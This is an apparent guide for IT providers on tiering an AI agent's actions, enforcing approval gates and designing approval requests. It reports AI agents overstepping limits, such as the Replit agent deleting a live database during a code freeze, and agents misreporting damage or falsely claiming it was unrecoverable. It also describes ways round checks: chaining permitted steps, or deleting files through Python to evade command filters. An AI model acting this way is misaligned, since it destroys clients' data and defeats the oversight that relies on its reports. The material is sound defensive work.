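The invented provider uses four packages: standard, after hours, read-only and off. It doesn't configure each client separately because six yes-or-no choices allow 64 combinations, and no technician will remember which one a client has.

Suppose a technician takes 20 minutes to check one configuration against the client's reply. Checking 40 different configurations would take more than 13 hours every quarter. With four packages, the technician would spend 80 minutes checking the packages and perhaps another 40 confirming that each client is in the right one, or two hours in all. The provider would also have to judge each vendor update against four configurations instead of 40.

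Providers can save settings for granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) as templates in Microsoft 365 Lighthouse, a management console, and reuse them for other clients, according to Microsoft. Each client still has to approve its own request, because a GDAP link works for only one client.

With packages, a mistake in the standard one affects 22 clients at once, so the provider should try any change to it on one client first. Clients may also want something that no package offers. A client whose limits fall between two packages gets the stricter one, as the dental practice did, because the looser one would give the agent permissions that the client had withheld. The practice therefore loses some useful clean-ups, but it can ask for its own configuration if it wants them.

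Business of Tech, a news service for providers, recommends that they publish standards for handling AI prompts and outputs and charge separately for exceptions. It also predicts that providers without a written standard for approving permissions will lose accounts after the first AI-related incident review, though it offers no evidence for this. Providers can fairly charge for a custom configuration if the price reflects the extra checking. The read-only and off packages should cost nothing extra, because a client that has to pay to say no may agree just to save money.

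The invented provider allows custom configurations for clients that have their own IT staff or a legal duty the packages can't meet. It reviews these configurations once a year. If three clients have asked for the same exception, it makes that exception a fifth package.

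## Sorting actions into those that run, wait or are refused

The invented provider told its clients that a technician would read every script and every deletion, and that small reversible changes would run without approval. It must now turn these statements into standing rules by assigning a tier to each kind of action its AI agent can propose.

### Four properties of an action

An action's tier depends on whether someone can undo it, how much harm it does if it is wrong, how many machines and clients it affects, and how sensitive the data is.

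Power settings and permanent deletions are easy to sort by reversibility, but other actions are less obvious. Restarting a laptop, for example, is only partly reversible, because any unsaved work is lost. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that a change may also be hard to reverse if it creates obligations to someone else, as a contract or a sale does.

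An AI agent's judgment is a poor guide to which actions can be undone. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe an accident in July 2025 at SaaStr, which was building software with an agent from Replit. The agent wiped a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then said the deletion could not be rolled back, but a restore worked. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a technician might approve a deletion on the agent's assurance that she could undo it. The provider can test each action by running it on its spare laptop, undoing it and checking what is still missing.

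The size of the harm depends on the machine as well as the action. Interrupting a receptionist's laptop for an hour is a nuisance, but losing the computer that stores a dental practice's X-rays for the same time may force the practice to send patients home. The harm also grows with the number of machines the action affects.

An action that changes nothing can still expose sensitive data, and a disclosure can't be undone. Providers can easily overlook this risk with screenshots. In one running installation of the remote management tool Breeze, the *AI Risk Engine* screen lists taking a screenshot among the low-risk actions that run automatically. That is reasonable if the screenshot shows only an error message, but less so if it also shows payroll data.

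### Refusals first, then permissions, then a person

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that checks every action in this order:

1. If a refusal rule matches, the action doesn't run, whatever the other rules allow.
2. If an automatic permission matches, the action runs.
3. Everything else waits for a person.

The order in which the software checks its rules matters when two rules match the same action. Suppose one rule permits changes to power settings and another forbids any change to a server. If the software checked the permitting rule first, it would let the agent change a server's power settings.

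This order has no place for a rule that says "always ask". If the provider permits restarts but wants a technician to decide on restarting the X-ray computer, the second step lets the restart run before the request reaches her. The provider can write the exception into the permission, so that it covers restarting any laptop except that one. Alternatively, it can let the most restrictive matching rule win, as in the prototype built by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

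Published designs differ on how to handle actions that no rule covers. Huang and Zhou's gate sends them to a person. Breeze blocks any tool that isn't registered, and IMDA likewise suggests denying new actions that have no approval policy. When a vendor adds a tool, the invented provider does better to refuse it, because no client has agreed to a tool that isn't on the capability sheet. If a known tool is used in a new way, the action can wait for a technician.

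The rules have to be enforced by software that the agent can't override. At SaaStr, the agent had repeatedly been told that the code was frozen, but its credentials still worked on the live database. IMDA therefore prefers using access controls to stop an agent from calling a tool, rather than instructing it not to.

A person should also assign the tiers. Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of rules that banned whole categories of action, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The model also classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't separate safe uses of "run script" from dangerous ones.

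### Four published schemes

The table compares four ways of dividing actions. Dayos is an automation company that sorted its own IT tickets, and CodeBuddy is a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. IMDA's framework describes both. The Breeze row is based on the product page for Breeze's *AI Risk Engine*.

| Scheme | Runs without approval from staff | Waits for a person | Agent may not do it |
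|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze | Reading; low-risk changes such as closing an alert | Scripts, patches, and restarts outside a maintenance window | A blocked tier that no administrator can unlock |
| Dayos | 60% of tickets, such as password resets, once the user confirms | 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems | 10%, such as security changes and new permissions |
| CodeBuddy | Reading files | Editing files, running commands, fetching web pages | Whatever the user's "deny" rules cover |
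| UT Austin | Reading; reversible changes, with a notice if other people share the thing changed | Emails, grades and deployments; deletions need two people or an emergency procedure | No tier of its own |

All four let the agent read without approval, and none lets it run a destructive command on its own by default. They differ most in how they treat actions between these two extremes.

Dayos scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. It counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent gives an impostor the new password, a technician can't undo what the impostor reads before she resets it again. A provider that copies this tier needs a reliable way to check who is asking for a reset. Dayos's account includes no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme but not how often the scheme fails.

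In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command. A user who approves one command therefore also creates a standing rule, possibly without realizing it. As a safeguard, CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command fits the approved pattern but looks suspicious, for example because it fetches a web page and also writes an unexpected file.

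Breeze moves some actions between tiers depending on the circumstances. A restart runs automatically during a maintenance window (a period set aside for such work) but waits for approval at other times. A script's reach has less effect. A script for a client's whole organisation stays in the same tier as one for a single machine, though the reviewer sees a warning about its scope. The installation's own list limits "run script" to ten machines at a time, which protects clients even if the reviewer misses the warning.

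UT Austin's two-person requirement for deletions seems to conflict with Aghion and Tirole's finding that two reviewers may each leave the checking to the other. The risk is smaller if the reviewers check different things. At the invented provider, a technician can read the script while the client's contact says whether anyone needs the folder.

### What official guidance says must wait

In May, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agentic AI. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) recommends that a human approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. IMDA's framework, updated in June, recommends approval at "significant checkpoints" and gives examples.

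| Action | Six cyber agencies | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently deleting data | Approval for critical records | Approval |
| Deleting logs or audit records | Hold the request until a person has reviewed and approved it | Not named |
| Resetting a system | Approval | Not named |
| Sending something out | Approval for network egress (data leaving the network) | Approval for sending communications |
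| Making a payment | Not named | Approval |
| Editing sensitive data | Approval if the impact is high | Approval |
| Unusual or uncertain situations | The agent stops and refers the matter to a person | Approval for atypical behaviour |

The agencies single out logs, and one of their scenarios shows the risk. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the organisation loses the evidence of what happened on its network.

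A provider can't apply every entry literally. The invented agent sends file names to the company that runs its AI model, so a rule that all outgoing data must wait for approval would hold up most of its 300 daily reads. The provider's clients have already agreed to that transfer, so the provider can permit it and make data sent anywhere else wait.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent should therefore not be able to exempt its own script from approval by labelling it "low risk".

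The agencies also advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, which is harder for providers to accept. An agent that can run any script as System on 2,500 machines goes against this advice, even if a technician approves each script. To follow the guidance closely, a provider would remove "run script" and let the agent choose from a list of tested scripts. The invented provider keeps "run script" because its clients agreed to it, but it should know that this goes beyond what the agencies recommend.

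The United Kingdom's NCSC, one of the six, published further advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to DIGIT, the NCSC advises organisations to identify "red lines" that an agent must not cross, and to specify which actions are permitted and when the agent should stop and seek approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance.

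### When a review is worth its cost

Neither document defines "high impact" in figures, but a provider can estimate where it begins. Let p be the share of proposals that are harmful and L the loss when a harmful one runs. Without review, the expected loss per proposal is p × L. If a reviewer refuses a share c of the harmful proposals, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L, so the review prevents p × c × L. If each review costs r, it pays when

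p × c × L > r.

Suppose p is 0.5%, c is 45% and r is $0.27, the cost of less than a minute of a technician's time. The 0.5% is an assumption. The 45% and the review time used to calculate the $0.27 come from an experiment with human reviewers, which the next section describes.

| Per proposal | $50 loss | $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | $0.25 | $100 |
| Loss that review prevents | $0.11 | $45 |
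| Cost of review | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Expected loss that remains | $0.14 | $55 |

Reviewing the small change costs more than it saves, while reviewing the large one saves more than 160 times its cost. Review breaks even at a loss of r ÷ (p × c), or $120. In practice the break-even loss is somewhat higher, because reviewers also delay good actions and sometimes refuse them.

Under the same formula, whether to review a change also depends on how many machines it affects and how unusual it is for the agent. A mistake that costs $50 on one machine costs $150 on three, so a routine change is worth reviewing once it affects three machines. A change that would cost $50 if it went wrong is also worth reviewing if the chance of harm is above 1.2%, which may well be the case when an agent does something it has never done for that client.

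L has to be the whole loss, including the client's. A provider that counted only its own cost of handling a complaint, say $100, would conclude that even deletions don't need a review.

Reviewing every change can make clients less safe, because the extra work may make technicians less attentive to serious changes. Suppose the invented provider's technicians also reviewed its 80 routine changes a day, where each harmful change causes a $50 loss. The extra reviews would cost $21.60 a day and prevent about $9 in losses. If the extra work also meant that technicians caught 40% of the harmful proposals among the 20 serious changes instead of 45%, the expected loss would rise by $100 a day, since each harmful serious change causes a $20,000 loss.

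Even an attentive reviewer leaves $55 of the original $100 expected loss per proposal. With 20 serious changes a day, a harmful one would get past the technicians about every 18 working days. A tested backup would help more than review does. If it reduced the loss from $20,000 to $500 of restoration work, the expected loss would fall to $2.50 per proposal without any review. Review would still be worthwhile, since it costs $0.27 and would prevent another $1.13 of expected loss.

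### When people write their own rules

Clients can also write standing rules. They decide what they want before anyone is in a hurry, so rules might protect them better than separate approvals. In August, Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, involving email, a trip to the airport and tidying up. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

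Participants used one of three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had allowed eight required actions in advance and left the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant should go ahead automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

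| | Approved each action | Model allowed some | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approved deleting the timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |

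After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time. All three groups felt about equally in control.

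The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. When the assistant then asked about overreach, they approved it two times out of three. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

Private information is the clearest case. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any required work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Participants also didn't always hold to an earlier refusal. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later chose "ask" as the rule and was then asked to approve the action. They approved it in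 24 of those cases.

The study doesn't show why this group approved so much. Its members saw requests only in categories where they had chosen "ask", so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others. This selection doesn't explain the overall result, though, because the 40% covers all seven actions for everyone, including actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the difference was slightly larger, at 25 points, in the original random sample. The bigger limitation is that nobody's money or files were at stake. The four broad categories may also have led people to choose "ask", since three of them mixed useful actions with overreach.

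The participants resemble a provider's client contacts more than its technicians. If the invented provider sent its clients a form with "yes", "ask" and "never" beside each kind of action, many would probably choose "ask" and feel they had been careful, when they had only postponed the decision and left it to a technician who knows less about their data.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests an "ask" rule would produce, with an estimate of how many. The invented provider can tell a typical client to expect one request about a serious change every two working days. It can also ask narrower questions. "Which folders must software never delete from?" produces a list a technician can use, while "May the agent delete files?" invites the answer "ask". A client that still wants to be asked should name the person who will answer and accept that the action won't run until that person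 does.

Narrow questions also make refusals less disruptive. The "never" rules in Yan's study blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Banning all deletion will leave a client with full disks, but banning it only in the accounts folder will cause little trouble.

### Harmless steps that add up

Sorting works on one action at a time, but an agent can reach a forbidden result through a series of actions that are each allowed. Huang and Zhou call such actions "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

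Suppose the invented agent changes a storage setting so that a laptop empties its recycle bin after one day. This action runs automatically because a technician can change the setting back. The agent then asks to move a large folder to the recycle bin. The technician, who did not see the first step, approves because she can restore the folder. Two days later the folder has been permanently deleted, although neither step was a permanent deletion by itself.

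Breeze's published tiers may allow something similar. According to its product page, a restart can run automatically inside a maintenance window, and according to the list in the running installation, the AI can create or change maintenance windows automatically. If both rules apply to the same installation, an agent could restart a server at noon by first creating a window for noon. A provider that uses Breeze can test this on a spare machine.

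Repeating permitted calls has the same effect. If the number of calls is unlimited, 62 permitted calls can change every machine that a typical client of the invented provider owns.

Three kinds of rule help:

- A limit on totals. The filter counts how often the agent has made the same change that day, and further calls wait once the count reaches the limit. Breeze applies limits per client organisation and per key.
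- A ban on changing the safeguards. The agent may not alter backups, logs, recycle bin settings, maintenance windows or its own permissions, because other rules rely on them.
- A request that shows the whole ticket. If the technician sees the earlier storage setting beside the proposed move, she has a chance of noticing what the two do together.

These rules catch only the combinations that someone has thought of or can spot in time. Scripts are the extreme case because one script can contain every step of a combination. The provider therefore classifies each script by the worst thing it could do, so every script waits for approval.

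### The invented provider's tiers

The provider's service manager wrote these rules for the standard package. Stricter packages can remove permissions from the first row but never add any.

| Tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| Runs, and the filter records it | Find a machine; show free disk space; list folders and file names; change a power setting; restart a service; restart a laptop after its user agrees; install software from the provider's list |
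| Waits for a technician | Every script; moving temporary files to the recycle bin; the third machine in a day to get the same routine change; a routine change the agent has never made for that client |
| Waits for a technician and the client's contact | Permanently deleting anything outside a temporary folder |
| Refused | Any machine the client left out, such as a server; one request that covers two clients; deleting logs; changing backups, security software or recycle bin settings; creating an administrator; changing the agent's own rules, keys or hours; any tool missing from the capability sheet |

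On most days, about 380 of the 400 proposals run, while 20 wait along with a few routine changes that are new or repeated. A refusal applies only to the agent, so a technician who needs to create an administrator can still do so under her own name.

Under the formula, moving temporary files to the recycle bin hardly needs a review, but it still waits for approval because of what the provider promised its clients.

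The last row gives less protection than it appears to, because a script can also delete logs, and only the technician who reads the script can stop it. The provider therefore keeps copies of its logs and backups on a system that the agent's keys can't open.

Under these rules, the filter finds no reason to refuse the script for the invented bookkeeper's laptop, but nothing permits it to run automatically, so it waits for approval. The technician sees that "Export_old" isn't a temporary folder and asks the client's contact about it. She no longer needs to know about the year-end files beforehand, but she still has to notice the second folder in the script.

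## Building the gate and the approval request

The invented provider's rules require a technician to approve every script before it runs. To enforce this, the provider needs software that blocks each script until she approves it, and an approval request that shows her what the script would do.

### Where the gate sits

Telling the agent to "ask a technician before deleting anything" isn't enough, as the accident at SaaStr showed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that some, including Claude Code and Cursor, accept plain-language rules that work only if the model follows them. The paper considers this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Both products also have stronger controls.

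*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports. In 28, including some of those 38, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, because the software shortens long sessions to save space. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it would still miss those the software had removed.

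Blocking dangerous commands by name helps a little. A rule against `rm`, the usual Linux command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a line of Python. A permitted command can also start a script that nobody has read. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools didn't cover the commands it typed.

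The gate therefore belongs between the agent and the remote management tool, where the invented provider already has its filter. The agent has no keys to clients' machines. It sends each tool call to the gate, and only the gate can pass the call on. To check that the agent can't bypass approval, a technician can try to reach the remote management tool from the agent's server without going through the gate, which should fail.

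Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *SemaClaw* that authorisation checks for personal AI agents should be part of the software that runs the agent's steps, not a setting in each application. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and recommend deterministic enforcement, in which applying the same rule to the same action always gives the same result. They found that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant requests, which is to let another AI model do the checking.

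A gate can also run on the client's machine. Keeper's *Agentic AI Access Policy* describes software that can allow an AI agent's action, deny it, or hold it for an administrator or the person using the machine. This software would catch actions that never pass through the provider's console, such as those of a coding assistant the client installed. But new policies start in a monitoring mode that records actions without stopping them, so a provider could install the product and still have no gate. Keeper recognises AI agents by their signature or behaviour. A script from the invented agent would arrive through the remote management tool and might not look like an AI agent's work, so the provider would also have to test whether Keeper recognises it.

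### From tool call to execution

The invented provider's gate follows this sequence:

```
for each tool call the agent makes:
    action = tool, full script, options, account, machine, client
    if the client hasn't agreed to it, or a rule refuses it: REFUSE
    if no rule lets it run without approval:
        store the action and the state of what it will change
        send the request to the approver; wait at most 60 minutes
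        if the answer is no, or there is no answer: REFUSE
        if the action, its target, the rules or the consent
            has changed since the request: REFUSE
        mark the approval as used
    create a key for this machine that expires in 5 minutes
    run the action once, then cancel the key
if any step fails, or the gate is down: REFUSE
```

The script that runs can differ from the one a person approved, so the gate runs its own stored copy and accepts no new version from the agent after approval. The copy has to include everything the script depends on. If the script calls a second file, the gate either stores that file too or rejects the script.

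The gate records the state of the target because a machine can change while a request is pending. For a folder, it can note the number of files, their total size and the date of the newest one. If the bookkeeper saves something in "Export_old" after the technician has looked at the request, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to propose the script again. Files in temporary folders are added and deleted every minute, so the provider lets the size of those folders change by up to a tenth instead of requiring an exact match.

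The gate marks the approval as used before it runs the script. If the connection then drops, the gate can't detect whether the script ran. Because some scripts do damage when they run twice, the gate doesn't try again, and a technician checks the laptop instead.

Short-lived keys limit what a leaked or forgotten key can do. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example from scientific computing. The system creates a new credential for each user at the start of every session, so an agent's jobs run under that user's identity and permissions. It also has approval controls for actions that change something. These mechanisms worked as designed in the paper's case studies, which didn't measure how much harm they prevent. The invented provider's keys are narrower, since each covers one machine for five minutes. If a remote management tool can't issue such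 keys, the gate can keep each client's permanent key and never pass it to the agent.

The invented software can keep a script waiting 30 days for an offline machine, and by then an approval based on today's files is of little use. The gate therefore sends a script only if the machine is online; otherwise, the request lapses.

Refusing all of the agent's requests while the gate is down stops the agent for all clients at once, including its harmless reads. Technicians can still do the work under their own names, so work on tickets slows but continues.

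*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of a strict gate. The gate ties each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw, but no person took part in this test. Instead, the gate blocked any action that its monitoring software classified as a violation or had too little evidence to classify. The researchers tested the gate with two small AI models. Each model did 120 runs designed to lead the agent into breaking the user's restrictions and 120 ordinary runs.

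| | Model A, no gate | Model A, gate | Model B, no gate | Model B, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions carried out | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate stopped most of the forbidden actions, but each model completed four fewer ordinary tasks. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to let reads bypass the gate. The loss was larger when the monitor received only part of the record of the agent's actions. Blocking every uncertain case then reduced the completion of ordinary tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. The invented provider does this for scripts whose effects the gate can't determine.

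### Approving a command, a plan or wider access

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent is working. Most ask about one command or tool call at a time. Others ask the user to approve a plan or to let the agent go beyond its current limits.

| | One command | A whole plan | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Code asks before it runs a command | Devin shows its plan, and later the finished code changes | Codex asks to go outside its sandbox, the restricted area it works in |
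| What the person can judge | Exactly what will run, if they can read it | Whether the approach makes sense | Whether the agent needs the access |
| What they may miss | The effect, and how it relates to earlier steps | Side effects that the plan doesn't mention | Everything the agent later does with the access |
| How long it lasts | One run | Until the task ends | Often until someone takes the access back |

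Approving commands one at a time can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is about to remove an old printer driver, install a new one and restart the print service. A technician who approves the removal and then refuses the installation leaves the client unable to print. If she sees the whole plan first, she can reject it before anything changes.

Approving a plan is still a poor substitute for reading the commands, as the deleted images at Wbcom Designs showed. The invented provider therefore uses plans as an extra step for long repairs. The technician approves the plan, the gate stops any call outside it, and she still reads each script before it runs.

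Requests for wider access are the easiest to answer carelessly, because granting one usually stops later requests. Many products put an "always allow" button beside the ordinary approval. Wang and colleagues warn that each click on it permanently widens what the agent may do, and that the products rarely offer a systematic way to narrow it again. The invented provider leaves the button out because "always allow" would be a new standing rule, which both the service manager and the client must agree to.

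Wang and colleagues also found that the most informative approval requests, such as those that compare a file before and after a change, tend to be the rarer ones. When products ask to run a single command, which is more common, many show little more than the command itself.

### A second administrator in Microsoft Intune

Microsoft Intune, the device management service, has a ready-made gate called Multi Admin Approval. It works between human administrators. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, an organisation chooses which kinds of change to protect and names a group of approvers for each. The kinds include apps, scripts for Windows devices, roles, several types of policy, and wiping, retiring or deleting a device. A protected change then goes through four steps:

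1. An administrator makes the change as usual and adds a business justification. Intune holds the change.
2. A different administrator from the approver group reads the request, adds notes if necessary, and approves or rejects it.
3. If the request is approved, the first administrator returns and selects "Complete". Only then does Intune apply the change.
4. If nobody takes the request further within three days, it expires.

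The rule covers even the most powerful administrators, and changing the approval policies also takes two accounts. CISA recommended the feature in March for high-impact changes, after a cyberattack on an American organisation. SANS, a security training company, reports that the attack wiped all the organisation's devices.

Intune's approval feature is awkward for a provider because it doesn't notify anyone of new requests. Microsoft suggests contacting approvers directly when a change is urgent, but the hypothetical provider, with a hard-to-undo change every 24 minutes, would need its own alerts. Microsoft also warns that turning on approval for role changes too early can block the role assignments that approvers need.

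The feature guards against one hijacked account by requiring a different account to approve the change. A technician with two administrator accounts might be able to approve her own request. Two of the provider's technicians could also approve a change the client has refused, because Intune requires a second administrator's approval but not the client's consent. Microsoft says the rule applies to any account in the organisation's tenant, which should include one an AI agent uses. The rule doesn't cover scripts that reach the same laptop through a separate remote management tool.

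Microsoft has added an AI reviewer to this process, the Change Review Agent, which it announced in November 2025. It assesses requests to run PowerShell scripts on Windows devices. (PowerShell is the main scripting language for managing Windows.) According to Microsoft's overview page, the agent combines vulnerability data from Microsoft Defender, information about risky accounts from Entra ID, and the history of similar requests in Intune. An administrator must start each run, which covers at most ten requests. The agent uses the permissions of the administrator who set it up.

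For each script, Microsoft's Change Review Agent recommends "approve", "reject" or "needs more info", with a summary of the script and the factors it considered. *Use the Change Review Agent* says that the administrator makes the final decision in every case. It also says that the logs don't include details of the recommendations, and that removing the agent deletes its past suggestions. An organisation that wants a record of the advice an approver received should therefore copy the recommendation into the approver's notes.

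In an independent test for MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot Agents in the Intune Admin Center* (2026), Ben Whitmore submitted a script containing a command that would try to delete items from the main Windows folder. The agent rated the risk as medium and recommended "needs more info". That was far from an approval, but it gave the approver less information than reading the command would have. Whitmore concluded that the agent was probably relying more on information about the request and the requester than on the script itself. He tested one script in March, in a public preview that Microsoft may since have improved. A provider can repeat the test with a harmless script that deletes a dummy folder.

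### Prompts that hide the effect

A gate can hold every script for approval and still fail because the approver doesn't understand what she is approving. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include many such cases. The reports cover 13 coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database.

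The researchers classed 158 of them as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of how harm could happen and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. Across the first two groups, 44% involved writing to files, for example replacing real content with placeholders, and 39% involved deleting files. The other 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys. In 42%, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on.

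Where the agent's reaction to its mistake was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in another 11%. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss.

User approval was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, often because of approval fatigue. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that didn't contain enough information for them to decide.

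Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it, with several symbols that only an experienced user could read. The prompt contained no explanation that this would change just one word. The user could also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, which could have allowed later edits to quite different files without approval.

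Short commands can reveal even less. The routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains, so a technician who sees only that line knows no more about what will happen than one who sees "run script".

These figures can't show how often agents damage files, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong. An AI agent also labelled the reports, although the researchers had labelled 100 by hand first and reviewed its output. The reports concern programmers working on their own machines. A provider's technician usually knows less about a client's files than a programmer knows about their own, so uninformative prompts may well be a bigger problem for technicians.

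Zhong and colleagues propose showing people results instead of commands. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them. It interrupts the agent only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes from the other three were still waiting for the user's review. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

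A provider can't simply install YoloFS on its clients' laptops, because it is built for Linux and the hypothetical bookkeeper uses Windows. YoloFS also can't hold back a restart or an outgoing message. But its central idea, showing a list of affected files instead of a command, would fit into any approval request.

### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the layout of a request matters when an action looks harmless unless the reviewer connects it with earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds "report.csv" from raw invoice rows and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

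Eighty volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through social media and did not pay, reviewed requests like this one. Each used one of four interfaces, so there were 20 people per interface:

- **Conventional prompt.** A short description of the action.
- **Exact details.** The description plus the precise file, recipient and other settings.
- **Full log.** The exact details, the user's original restriction and every earlier step in order of time.
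- **Linked account.** The same facts as the full log, arranged around a statement of what the action would do. In the example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the steps behind the statement.

The linked account did not include whether the action broke the restriction, because that would have given its users an answer the others didn't have. After two practice requests, each person decided on 12 more, six of them unsafe. The resulting 960 decisions covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

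| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Full log | Linked account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions right | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
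| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the conventional prompt and the linked account, while the median time roughly doubled. Giving people the information in a full log was enough to achieve nearly three-quarters of that reduction, bringing the rate down to 32.5%.

It is less certain whether arranging the facts helps. People with the linked account approved ten fewer unsafe requests than people with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked account reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals and 3.8 points more (the 95% credible interval). The linked account may therefore be much better than the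 log, or slightly worse.

The interval is wide because the 960 decisions came from only 80 people, and a person who trusts one request tends to trust the next. In the log group, the average participant approved about two of the six unsafe requests, so two people who approved all six would account for most of the ten-approval gap. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. The differences in comprehension and in legitimate approvals were similarly uncertain, but the time saved was a little clearer, at about five seconds per decision.

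The linked account didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through three others.

The cost calculation for the invented provider used the conventional prompt's results. Reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests and took 16.3 seconds per review, which costs $0.27 if a technician's time is worth $60 an hour. With the linked account, they would refuse 75.8%, and each review would cost $0.55. If each change could cause a $20,000 loss and 0.5% of proposals are harmful, the expected loss remaining after review would fall from $55 to about $24 per proposal. Reviewing 20 such changes a day would take 11 minutes instead of five and a half, and the technicians would wrongly refuse about one more good proposal a day.

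In the same terms, the linked account would save about $8 more per proposal than the full log, but the interval runs from a saving of nearly $20 to a loss of nearly $4. A provider that already shows its technicians a full log has no urgent reason to replace it, but one that shows them a bare command has much more to gain. Actual savings could also be much smaller, since half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and a technician would see far fewer unsafe ones.

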